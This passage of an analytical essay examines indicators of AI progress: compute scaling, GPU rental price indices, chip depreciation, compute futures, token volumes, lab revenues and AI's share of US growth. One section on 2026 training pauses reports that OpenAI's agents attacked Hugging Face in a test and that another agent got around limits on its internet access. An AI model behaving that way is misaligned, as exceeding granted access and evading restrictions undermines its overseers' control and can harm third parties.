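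So we can infer very little from the index's steady rise about whether the extra spending is working. The rise doesn't show that practical usefulness is growing steadily either, because a point on the index has no fixed economic value. The last few points before a model can finish a week's work unaided might matter far more than the same number of points earlier.

An acceleration that growth in compute did not explain would show up as a larger gain in the index per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose training compute kept growing fivefold a year and the index began to rise by 30 points a year instead of 15. The gain per tenfold increase would double from about 21 points to 43, and something other than hardware would have to account for the doubling. If training compute had instead grown 25-fold a year, the old relationship would have predicted the 30-point rise.

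Something similar has already happened on a small scale. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four capability metrics, and that reasoning models had driven the acceleration. After the initial training, developers train these models to work through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from such later techniques, although more computing power in the initial training still helps. Nobody could have predicted that change from capex. But progress then settled into a new steady trend, so one unexplained rise in the index isn't enough to show that AI is accelerating its own development.

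A stricter test is the threshold for a self-sustaining software loop in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. They put this threshold at a gain of at least 15% in AI research productivity for each additional point on the index. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9%, though it has been rising. That estimate depends heavily on how much AI engineers say the tools help them.

The main obstacle to using these tests is that labs have mostly stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for training. Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. If the index jumped next spring, outsiders might need months to work out whether a lab had found a better method or had given one model a much larger share of its chips.

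### Training pauses in 2026

A lab can also have the chips and choose not to train on them. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The pause followed a test in July in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and inference in which they use tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

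Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks over the summer. It also said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

These pauses would not have shown up in the spending figures. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. A lab that pauses training still owes money for the capacity it has reserved, and it can use the idle training chips to serve customers, so token counts might even rise. If regulators or the labs stopped frontier training for a year, earlier orders could keep capex growing for much of that time.

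The reasons for the pauses are better evidence about capability than the spending is. OpenAI had enough computing power to continue but stopped because its agents had done things it couldn't reliably prevent. Slower progress after a pause therefore wouldn't be evidence that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI's pause also doesn't show that a takeoff is near, since a model can be dangerous at hacking without being able to do original research.

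## Reading GPU rental prices

GPU rental prices can respond to a change in demand for computing within days, while orders and capex take months or years. Nobody can add many working chips in a week, so if more customers want them, the price rises until some customers drop out. The price settles at about what one more hour is worth to the marginal renter, the customer who is only just willing to pay it.

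Suppose 100 chips are available to rent, 100 customers would each pay at least $2.50 an hour for one, and the next-highest offer is $2.40. The price will end up between $2.40 and $2.50, even if one of those customers would have paid $300. So if a lab discovered an extremely valuable use for its chips, the discovery would not affect the price until the lab tried to rent more.

### On-demand, spot and contract prices

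An on-demand customer rents by the hour with no commitment. A spot customer gets spare capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice. Index publishers also use "spot" more loosely to mean any price for immediate use. A contract customer agrees on a price for months or years and often pays part of it in advance.

On-demand providers seldom change their prices, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an early 2026 report by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis. When demand rises, they sell out first and raise prices later, so a flat on-demand price can hide a severe shortage. The share of chips in use is a better indicator than price in the on-demand market.

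Most computing power never reaches this market. Hyperscalers use many of their chips themselves, and AI labs mostly rent under four- or five-year contracts for clusters of at least 50 megawatts (about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs). Labs have also been renewing their contracts for older chips, which keeps those chips off the market. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive indicator because it reflects demand from smaller customers and overflow from large ones.

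A small change in total demand can move the rental price a lot when owners and long contracts tie up most of the chips. If they tie up 900,000 of a million chips, only 100,000 are left to rent. A 3% rise or fall in total demand is 30,000 chips, or 30% of what is left.

### Why the indices disagree

An index of GPU rental prices depends on which quotes it includes and how it weights them. Under its draft rules, CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) collects listed on-demand prices for Nvidia's H100 every hour from 15 providers, none of them hyperscalers. It excludes any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33% since the last accepted figure or is more than 60% away from the median. It then averages the remaining quotes, limiting any one provider's weight to 25%.

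These safeguards remove errors, but they can also remove real price changes. If a provider doubles its price because of a shortage, the index excludes that provider until its price is within 30% of the median. The average can also move when no price has changed. If ten listings cost $2 and ten cost $3, the average is $2.50, but it rises to $3 if the $2 listings sell out and disappear.

Other indices use different prices. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about prices under one-year contracts, and publishes the range covering the middle half of the answers. Silicon Data collects listings from about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, and tracks neoclouds and hyperscalers separately. Ornn publishes its own price for each chip and brokers capacity between data centres and startups.

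In May 2026 Silicon Data's H100 index rose gradually to $2.64 an hour, while Ornn's jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, a guide that favours Silicon Data, suggests that volatile indices cover a narrower part of the market, which is plausible but unproven. Around that time Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported from Ornn's data that H100 rents had risen 63% in a month, a jump that Silicon Data's index did not show. Anyone who took it as a sudden change in demand for AI would have had to reverse that conclusion within weeks.

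The quoted price depends even more on the type of seller than on the choice of index. The same guide gives about $2.60 for an H100 at a neocloud and $7.40 at a hyperscaler, nearly three times as much. Hyperscalers' list prices rarely change, and large customers negotiate their own rates.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The table shows hourly H100 prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column gives the midpoint of the surveyed range. The composite combines listed and surveyed prices and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds.

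| Period | One-year contract | Composite index | On-demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 | – |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – | Sold out |

Between October and March, the price of a one-year contract rose by 38%, while the same firm's composite for the same chip fell by 1%. The large cloud providers barely changed their list prices, which is probably why the composite didn't reflect the shortage. The contract figure is the better guide to scarcity, but it is imprecise. In March the middle half of contracts ranged from $2.00 to $2.70, a wider gap than the increase since October.

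By October 2026, rents were higher than in January for every chip that Andreessen Horowitz examined in Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), report this analysis but give different figures for the increases.

| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, Russian article |
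|---|---|---|
| A100 (released 2020) | Some | 9% |
| H100 (2022) | 35% | 54% |
| H200 (2024) | 160% | 143% |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation chip) | About 65% | 73% |

The Russian article has probably mislabelled its figures. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents were 9% to 143% above the level implied by six-year depreciation, and 9% and 143% are the lowest and highest figures in the other column. Silicon Data's H100 price supports the smaller increase. It rose about 40%, from just under $2 at the start of the year, according to 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, to $2.77 in early October, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*.

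For the B200 the two indices are much further apart. Silicon Data's price rose from just under $5 to $5.86, or about 20%, compared with 120% in Ornn's data. If both indices ended near $5.86, Ornn's must have started the year at about $2.70. It is safe to conclude that B200 rents rose, but not that they doubled. (Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in the answer, since a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announces an investment in the company that supplied the data.)

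According to the blog post *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon raised the price of reserving an H100 in advance by 15% between August and October, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour. Hyperscalers seldom raise list prices, and usually do so late, so an increase is useful confirmation.

### Why an old chip should get cheaper

A renter wants computation, so an old chip has to compete with a new one on the cost of the work it does. By Epoch AI's measure a B200 does as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. At $5.86 for the B200, an H100 should rent for no more than

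$5.86 ÷ 2.5 ≈ $2.34.

The H100 rented for $2.77, which is 18% more than the B200 for the same arithmetic. Some customers may have been unable to get a B200, or may have had work that didn't benefit from one. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still be the best value for training. The gap between the two chips should be far wider for inference with the largest models. SemiAnalysis also reports that Blackwell chips now produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier, though part of that gain comes from better software. At that ratio, an H100 used only for such inference would rent for about 20 cents.

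As new chips arrive, the rental price of older ones should keep falling until it no longer covers the cost of running them. If the price rises instead, demand is growing faster than the total supply of chips, including the new ones.

### Michael Burry and the six-year chip

In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of overstating how long their chips last. He expected chips to be outdated in two or three years. Companies depreciate chips by spreading their cost over their expected useful life, so assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which added $2.59 billion to that year's profit, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026).

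GPUs don't wear out quickly. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that an American research cluster replaced fewer than 1% of its A100s and H100s a year, and that Google ran one older chip model for nine years. The dispute over GPU lifespans is about how long a chip can earn enough to be worth keeping.

Straight-line depreciation, which writes off the same amount each year, matches a chip's real value only if its earnings stay roughly constant. Suppose a chip costs $36,000 and earns that much over six years, after running costs. If it earns $6,000 every year, it has $24,000 left to earn after two years, and the accounts also show $24,000. But if it earns $11,000 in the first year and $2,000 less each year after that, it has only $16,000 left to earn after two years. The accounts still show $24,000, which is 50% more than the chip is worth.

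Andreessen Horowitz's comparison is therefore too lenient. It counts a rent as strong if it has fallen by less than straight-line depreciation, but the accounts require the rent to hold steady. The rent on a one-year H100 contract fell by 43% from late 2023 to October 2025, so Burry had a reasonable case when he made it. By April 2026 the rent was only 19% below its 2023 level, and Silicon Data's index has risen since then.

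*Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) made a similar case using bitcoin-mining machines. Their owners depreciated them over five years, but their economic life was about 16 months. However, bitcoin miners compete for a nearly fixed number of new coins, so each better machine takes income from the older ones. Demand for AI computing, by contrast, can grow, and so far it has grown enough to keep old chips busy.

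Some of the other evidence against Burry is weaker than it looks. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an estimate that AI computing brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of recorded depreciation. But the $21 billion is calculated using the useful lives that Burry disputes. If the assets lasted half as long, depreciation would be about $42 billion and the industry would be losing money. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports Nvidia's statement that six-year-old A100s are fully utilised, but utilisation doesn't measure what their owners can charge.

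Renewal prices are a better test. CoreWeave's H100 customers were renewing at only 5% below the original price in late 2025, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*, and SemiAnalysis later found some renewing at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, warns that such a price may reflect the relationship between the provider and the customer. Microsoft, for example, provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

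Burry was wrong that the H100 would become worthless within three years. It is too early to know whether he is wrong about chips bought in 2026, which owners will still need to rent out profitably in 2030, in competition with a far larger number of newer chips.

### Demand, supply and software

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supply was also late. Memory prices had jumped, server makers had raised their own prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected them to be profitable. Customers made the shortage worse by holding on to chips they might not be able to rent again.

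Better software can raise the rental price of older GPUs by letting them do more useful work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models have this effect because companies can run them cheaply on rented older GPUs. In its comparison, the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed tasks for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

Each explanation predicts something different in other data.

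| Cause of a price rise | What to check | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger demand | Usage and revenue grow while many new chips start work | Cloud revenue was growing fast, and chip sales were still rising |
| Late supply | Fewer chips start work than planned, and prices fall once they do | Deliveries were late, but prices were still high after new clusters opened |
| Better software | Old chips gain on new ones, and do more work per hour | The A100 rose least of the chips Ornn tracked |
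| Hoarding | Customers rent chips but leave many idle | Some renters sublet capacity, but nobody publishes how much sits idle |

Stronger demand is probably the main cause of the rise in rents. In early 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to open by August or September, and H100 rents were still well above their January level in October. A supply delay alone would have raised rents only temporarily. Software may explain why the A100 held its value, but it can't easily explain why rents for newer chips rose more.

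This is strong evidence against present overbuilding, but much weaker evidence of a takeoff. A clearer sign would be labs outbidding everyone else for short contracts at prices their sales couldn't justify, since that would suggest they valued the compute for their own research. SemiAnalysis did see labs seeking contracts under four years, but they were adding capacity while they waited for new clusters, and their revenue was also growing quickly.

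### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. In August 2026, CME Group, the largest American derivatives exchange, announced futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices, starting on 5 October (CME Group 2026). Each contract covers a month's rent, about $2,000 for an H100 at the October price. Al Bayan reports that CME planned contracts up to 36 months ahead. A rival exchange, ICE, plans futures on Ornn's index.

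None of these futures trades yet. In September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). It then postponed its decision by at least 60 more days, so trading can't begin before early 2027, udn reports. The CFTC worries that most rents come from private deals and that a few large suppliers could manipulate an index. People can already bet on GPU prices on the prediction market Kalshi, and CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, has complained about the difference in treatment (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). But the Kalshi bet that Semafor describes was on the B200's price that same week, so it was a poor guide to long-term expectations.

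A forward curve, the set of prices for successive future dates, would show how long traders expect a shortage to last. Existing contracts already contain a rough version. If a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract $2.20, the implied rent in the second year is

2 × $2.20 − $2.40 = $2.00.

The prices in this calculation are invented, and it ignores interest and advance payments. SemiAnalysis sells price figures for contracts of up to five years, and Ornn publishes forward prices. But in a public market, anyone who disagreed with such prices could bet against them.

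The most useful figure would be the forward price of an H100 hour three years ahead. If the industry develops normally, better chips should be plentiful by then, so that price should be well below today's. A price above today's would mean traders expect demand to outgrow several more years of chip production, which is considerably more likely if they think a takeoff is near. Forward prices for a range of dates would also directly test whether six years is a reasonable life for a chip. However, neoclouds and their lenders want protection against falling rents, and if they sell more futures than AI companies want to buy, the forward price will be lower than the rent traders expect.

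## Reading token volumes and inference demand

Token counts and AI revenue record inference that has already happened, unlike forward prices, chip orders and capital spending. This makes them some of the best evidence against the claim that companies are overbuilding. But tokens measure the amount of text rather than the amount of work done, and one job can take hundreds of times as many tokens as another.

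### Four kinds of token

Input tokens are what the model receives, such as a question or a file. Output tokens are what it generates. Reasoning tokens are output that a model generates while working through a problem, before its final answer. The user usually sees at most a summary of them, but the provider must generate them all and normally charges for them as output. Cached tokens are input that the provider has already processed and stored. Reusing them takes little computation, and providers often charge about a tenth of the usual input price for them.

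Cached tokens matter most for agents, because the model rereads the history of the job at every step. Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of code and instructions and takes 20 steps. At each step it writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, which it then discards, and 500 visible tokens. It also gets back 1,500 tokens of files or test results, so its history grows by 2,000 tokens a step. The table compares this agent with a chatbot answering one question (all the numbers are invented).

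| One task | New input | Cached input | Reasoning | Visible output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Answer with reasoning | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Coding agent, 20 steps | 48,000 | 532,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 610,000 |

The agent uses about 400 times as many tokens as the quick answer, so a company's total can multiply when customers move from chat to agents, even if the number of jobs does not increase. If the provider leaves out cached tokens, the agent's total drops from 610,000 to 78,000, and companies rarely explain which kinds of token their headline totals include. The count for the same text can also change if a new model divides it into tokens differently.

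### What the companies publish

Google has the longest public series. The May figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 below come from Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), and the July and October 2025 figures come from Alphabet's earnings calls. The API columns count only what developers and businesses send to the models through a programming interface. Google's other API figures come from Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), Business Chief's *Big Tech Earnings* (2026) and Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

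| Date | Google, all products (per month) | Google API (per minute) | OpenAI API (per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | – | – | 0.2–0.3 billion |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – | – |
| May 2025 | About 480 trillion | – | – |
| July 2025 | Over 980 trillion | – | – |
| October 2025 | Over 1,300 trillion | 7 billion | 6 billion |
| March–April 2026 | – | Over 16 billion | Over 15 billion |
| May 2026 | Over 3,200 trillion | About 19 billion | – |
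| October 2026 | – | Nearly 32 billion | – |

Google's token total grew 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and about sevenfold in the year after. Much of the first increase probably came from Google's own decisions to add AI summaries to search results in more countries and to introduce reasoning models. In May 2026, the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month. If the total includes the API, three quarters of Google's tokens came from its own products.

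The API series therefore tracks demand better, and it has grown quite steadily. Volume rose by 60% in the first quarter of 2026 and by about 40% in each of the next two quarters. Over the year to October it rose about 4.6-fold.

OpenAI's API figures exclude ChatGPT, its most widely used product. Accounts of the company's 2025 developer conference differ on the API's 2023 volume. A transcript on Coconote gives 300 million tokens a minute, while *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives 200 million. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion for October 2025, a 20- or 30-fold increase in two years. By March 2026 the volume was above 15 billion, according to OpenAI.

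Microsoft's figures are harder to compare over time because they use different measures. The company processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, half of them in March. In the fiscal year to June, it processed more than 500 trillion through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. In January 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that more than 250 customers were on track to process over a trillion tokens each on Foundry that year, according to The Tribune's *We've built an AI business larger than some of our biggest franchises* (2026). That implies a minimum of only 250 trillion tokens, half the earlier Foundry total, so it doesn't show whether usage grew.

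OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, publishes much more detail about a much smaller market. Its data leave out consumer apps and companies that buy directly from a lab. *State of AI* (2025), its study with Andreessen Horowitz, examined more than 100 trillion tokens. In under two years, the average input had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Total tokens per request therefore rose roughly fourfold.

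### From tokens to tasks

Suppose a provider's token count rises tenfold in a year. If models reason for longer and read more material, so that each task takes four times as many tokens, the number of tasks has risen by only

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times.

The fourfold rise on OpenRouter suggests this correction is realistic. It may be too small, because an agent can make dozens of requests to finish one task.

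The same arithmetic works for money:

total spending = tasks × tokens per task × price per token.

If the price per token falls by 70% over the same year, a task that uses four times as many tokens costs 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times as much as before. With 2.5 times as many tasks, total spending is 2.5 × 1.2 = 3 times the old level. Someone could accurately report that token usage rose tenfold, that the price per token fell by 70%, or that the cost per task rose by 20%.

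More tokens per task can also mean more valuable work. An agent that repairs a program has done more than a chatbot that explains the error message, but dividing by tasks treats them as equal. The tenfold figure still measures how much text the data centres processed, but customer spending is a better guide to the value customers received.

### The price of a finished task

Studies agree that a given level of performance is getting cheaper, but their estimates of how fast differ. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark and found that it was falling five- to tenfold a year. Part of the gap arises because the cost of running a benchmark includes the extra tokens a reasoning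 model uses to get the answer right, while the price per token does not.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust list prices. It compared reasoning models on the same tasks and found that the model with the lower price per token sometimes cost more to use, because it generated many more reasoning tokens.

Customers can pay more per task even while every fixed task gets cheaper, because they keep choosing harder tasks and better models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent benchmark progress has required more expensive models. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in June 2026 that cost had suddenly become a huge problem for customers, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI*, which relays a report by Axios. Microsoft's new coding assistant, Copilot Fusion, costs roughly $5.50 per task on average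 in a benchmark comparison cited in Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Microsoft advertises this as up to 77% cheaper than the alternatives, so the most expensive alternative would cost about $24 per task.

Google's experience is the opposite because its product has changed less. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the cost of an answer in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google's search engine, had fallen to its lowest since launch, despite the use of more powerful models. A search answer is close to a fixed task, so its falling cost is the right measure of technical progress. What customers do with the savings matters more for predicting demand for chips.

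### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap steam power was worth using in many more places. Many people in the AI industry expect the same of tokens. Whether the Jevons effect occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. A lower price raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1.

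On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of its GPT-5.6 model, by 80%, according to businessnovinite.bg's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години* (2026). OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue from the model as before. If demand has a constant price elasticity of ε, the cut multiplies the number of tokens sold by 5^ε, with the following results.

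| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | Falls by 55% |
| 1 | 5 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | Rises 2.2-fold |

The OpenRouter study found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of less than 0.1. But it compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show how usage would change if the same model became cheaper. It also can't measure uses that become worthwhile only once every provider cuts prices.

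Growth over time has the reverse problem, since attributing all of it to cheaper tokens would make the elasticity look much too high. Google's API volume more than quadrupled in a year, but the models also improved, and people would have bought more even at the old prices. Luna's price cut is a cleaner test because the model stayed the same, but OpenAI would also have to publish sales for its other models to show how much of Luna's growth came from customers switching. Luna originally cost a fifth as much as Sol, the most powerful version. If Sol's price hasn't changed, Luna now costs a twenty-fifth as much, and a customer who moves an existing job from Sol to Luna adds to Luna's volume while paying OpenAI 96% less.

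When better software halves the computing needed for each task, the industry needs more chips only if the number of tasks more than doubles. It can need fewer chips even while it produces more tokens, if the computing needed for each token falls enough.

### Paid use, free use and use nobody asked for

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers in March 2026, so about one user in 18 paid. Free users represent real demand in that they chose to use the product, but no price limits how much of it they want, and OpenAI could cut their usage limits at any time.

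Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, are even weaker evidence of demand. They reached more than 2.5 billion people a month in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. Most of those people had simply typed in a search, and Google can raise its token count by showing summaries on more pages. Google may recover the cost through advertising, but these tokens reflect its product strategy at least as much as public demand for AI.

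Paid tokens can be wasted too. Some companies rank employees by how many tokens they use, which has led to a habit called "tokenmaxxing". OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and Altman has found someone elsewhere who uses more. Employees who want to climb these rankings have a reason to inflate their usage, just as chip buyers have a reason to pad their orders. When managers start to watch spending, they will cut that inflated usage first.

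Usage-based billing is worth watching because customers pay more when they use more. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Microsoft Copilot customers billed this way rose by more than 75% in the third quarter of 2026, and that the use of credits for agents on GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, more than doubled. Microsoft has given only growth rates, though, so the totals could still be small.

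### Checking tokens against revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose tenfold, from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. API tokens rose 20- or 30-fold over roughly the same period. The token count covers only the API, while most of the revenue came from elsewhere or from sources OpenAI hasn't separated. Still, using the token count to estimate OpenAI's revenue growth would have overstated it by a factor of two or three.

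The Stack reported that by March 2026 OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month, a little over 40% of it from business customers. Its API was processing about 650 trillion tokens a month. If all the business revenue had come from the API, OpenAI would have earned about $1.20 per million tokens. The actual figure was lower because some of that revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

Anthropic offers stronger evidence of paying demand. At the end of September, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, and more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)). Some of that growth may be spending that moved from OpenAI, so total spending across labs is a better measure of demand than spending at the fastest-growing one. HotNews.ro cites data from Ramp, a company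 that handles business expenses, showing that firms now spend more on Anthropic than on OpenAI.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 145% to 47%, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. If so, Anthropic would struggle to pay for its computing commitments, which have reached about $895 billion.

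A shortage of chips is at least as likely an explanation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing capacity under short-term commitments, which cost far more than multiyear ones. A company that was running out of customers would be unlikely to do that unless it wanted the chips for research. Fourth-quarter revenue should help settle this, because if chips were the limit, sales should speed up again once more capacity is running.

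The broadest check is the cloud market, where companies rent the computers that run most of these models. The research firm Synergy puts its revenue at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year, with AI-specific services providing about a third (TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026)). That is about $56 billion for AI and $112 billion for everything else. The whole market was $108 billion a year earlier, so ordinary cloud services must have grown too, even if AI revenue was zero then. Some of that growth is indirectly due to AI. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that all three of the largest cloud companies say customers running AI also buy more storage and other basic services.

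Individual companies' growth rates need careful interpretation. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% to $30.7 billion, but this includes TPU systems that Google sold to other data-centre operators. Those sales are capital spending by the buyers and don't show that anyone has used the chips yet. Microsoft reported in April that its AI business was earning $37 billion a year, up 123%, but it doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from OpenAI.

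### Money that AI companies pay one another

If all of the roughly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter went to companies in Synergy's count, Anthropic alone provided nearly a fifth of the world's AI cloud revenue. Synergy also now counts the labs as sellers of cloud services. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 for access to Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 to run it. A total that includes both payments shows $160 of revenue, but only the bank's $100 came from outside the industry.

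The lab may also be spending its investors' money. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Google invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on Google's chips, Google Cloud reports $10 billion of revenue even if the lab's own customers have paid it nothing. The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* (2026) notes that nobody outside Google can tell how much of its order backlog comes from such circular deals.

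Some of the labs' customers are other AI companies. Some developers buy Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has been trying to limit. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much revenue it gets from distillation. A rival that buys millions of answers for training will probably buy fewer once its own model is good enough, whereas a bank that relies on Claude every day is likely to keep paying.

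The best measure of demand would be total spending on AI by households and non-AI businesses, with each dollar counted once, but no company publishes this figure. Adding up the labs' sales to outside customers comes closest, though it misses AI that people buy as part of other products.

### Usage in a takeoff

If AI became able to do far more kinds of work, paid usage should grow faster than its recent trend. As a rough baseline, usage of Google's API has grown 40% to 60% a quarter. Two consecutive quarters of growth above 100% would be hard to explain only by models using more tokens to reason, especially if customers were also paying more per task and the growth extended well beyond programming. The same growth in free search summaries would be very weak evidence that AI could do more kinds of work.

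But a shortage could hide the break. Google says that demand for its AI exceeds what it can supply. A provider with no spare chips can serve more tokens only by adding capacity or using it more efficiently, so its token count tracks supply, and rising rents or stricter usage limits would reveal extra demand sooner. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecasts that the company's cloud revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, barely faster than the 39% of the third quarter. His forecast may reflect an expectation that demand will stay on trend, or just how much capacity Amazon can build.

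Better models might also finish the same job with fewer tokens. An agent that gets a repair right on the first attempt doesn't need the next 19 steps, so the number of tasks could multiply while the token count barely changed.

An intelligence explosion inside a lab could even reduce public usage. Suppose a lab uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, then cuts the customers' share to a fifth because its models have become so good at research. With the same chips and software, the tokens it sells fall by 60%, while research computing rises by 60%. Its sales would look like those of a company with a failing product, but it would keep renting every chip it could get.

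## How much of US economic growth comes from AI investment

Estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025, based on the national accounts, range from almost nothing to 92%. They differ mostly because of accounting choices, not disagreement about how much companies spent. After subtracting imported equipment, computers and data centres contributed roughly 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in 2025. Counting all business software as AI raises the figure to about 0.5 points. Both figures measure the cost of building AI capacity in the United States, which is very weak evidence about what AI can do.

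### A $100 server

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces within its borders. Statisticians usually estimate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The formula subtracts imports because the other items include foreign goods. Suppose a cloud company buys a server for $100, of which $80 pays for imported content. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $80, so GDP rises by $20, the value of the work done in the United States. If the whole server came from abroad, GDP would not change.

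Counting the full $100 credits the American economy with work done in Taiwan or Mexico. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made the opposite mistake, which is like counting only the $80. It concluded in late 2026 that AI investment was holding back US growth, because imports of AI equipment had subtracted about 1.5 points in the third quarter. But those imports are also counted as investment or inventories, which add back the same amount.

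The real split is less clear than in the example because Nvidia designs its chips in America and has them made abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, warn that the national accounts may miss some of the income such companies earn in the United States. If $30 of the $80 were Nvidia's profit and statisticians did not record it as an export, measured GDP would rise by $20 instead of $50.

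The import-adjusted figure is the right one for judging the American economy, but the full $100 better indicates how much computing power is being added, because a server made in Mexico does as much computing as one made in Texas.

### Shares of GDP and shares of growth

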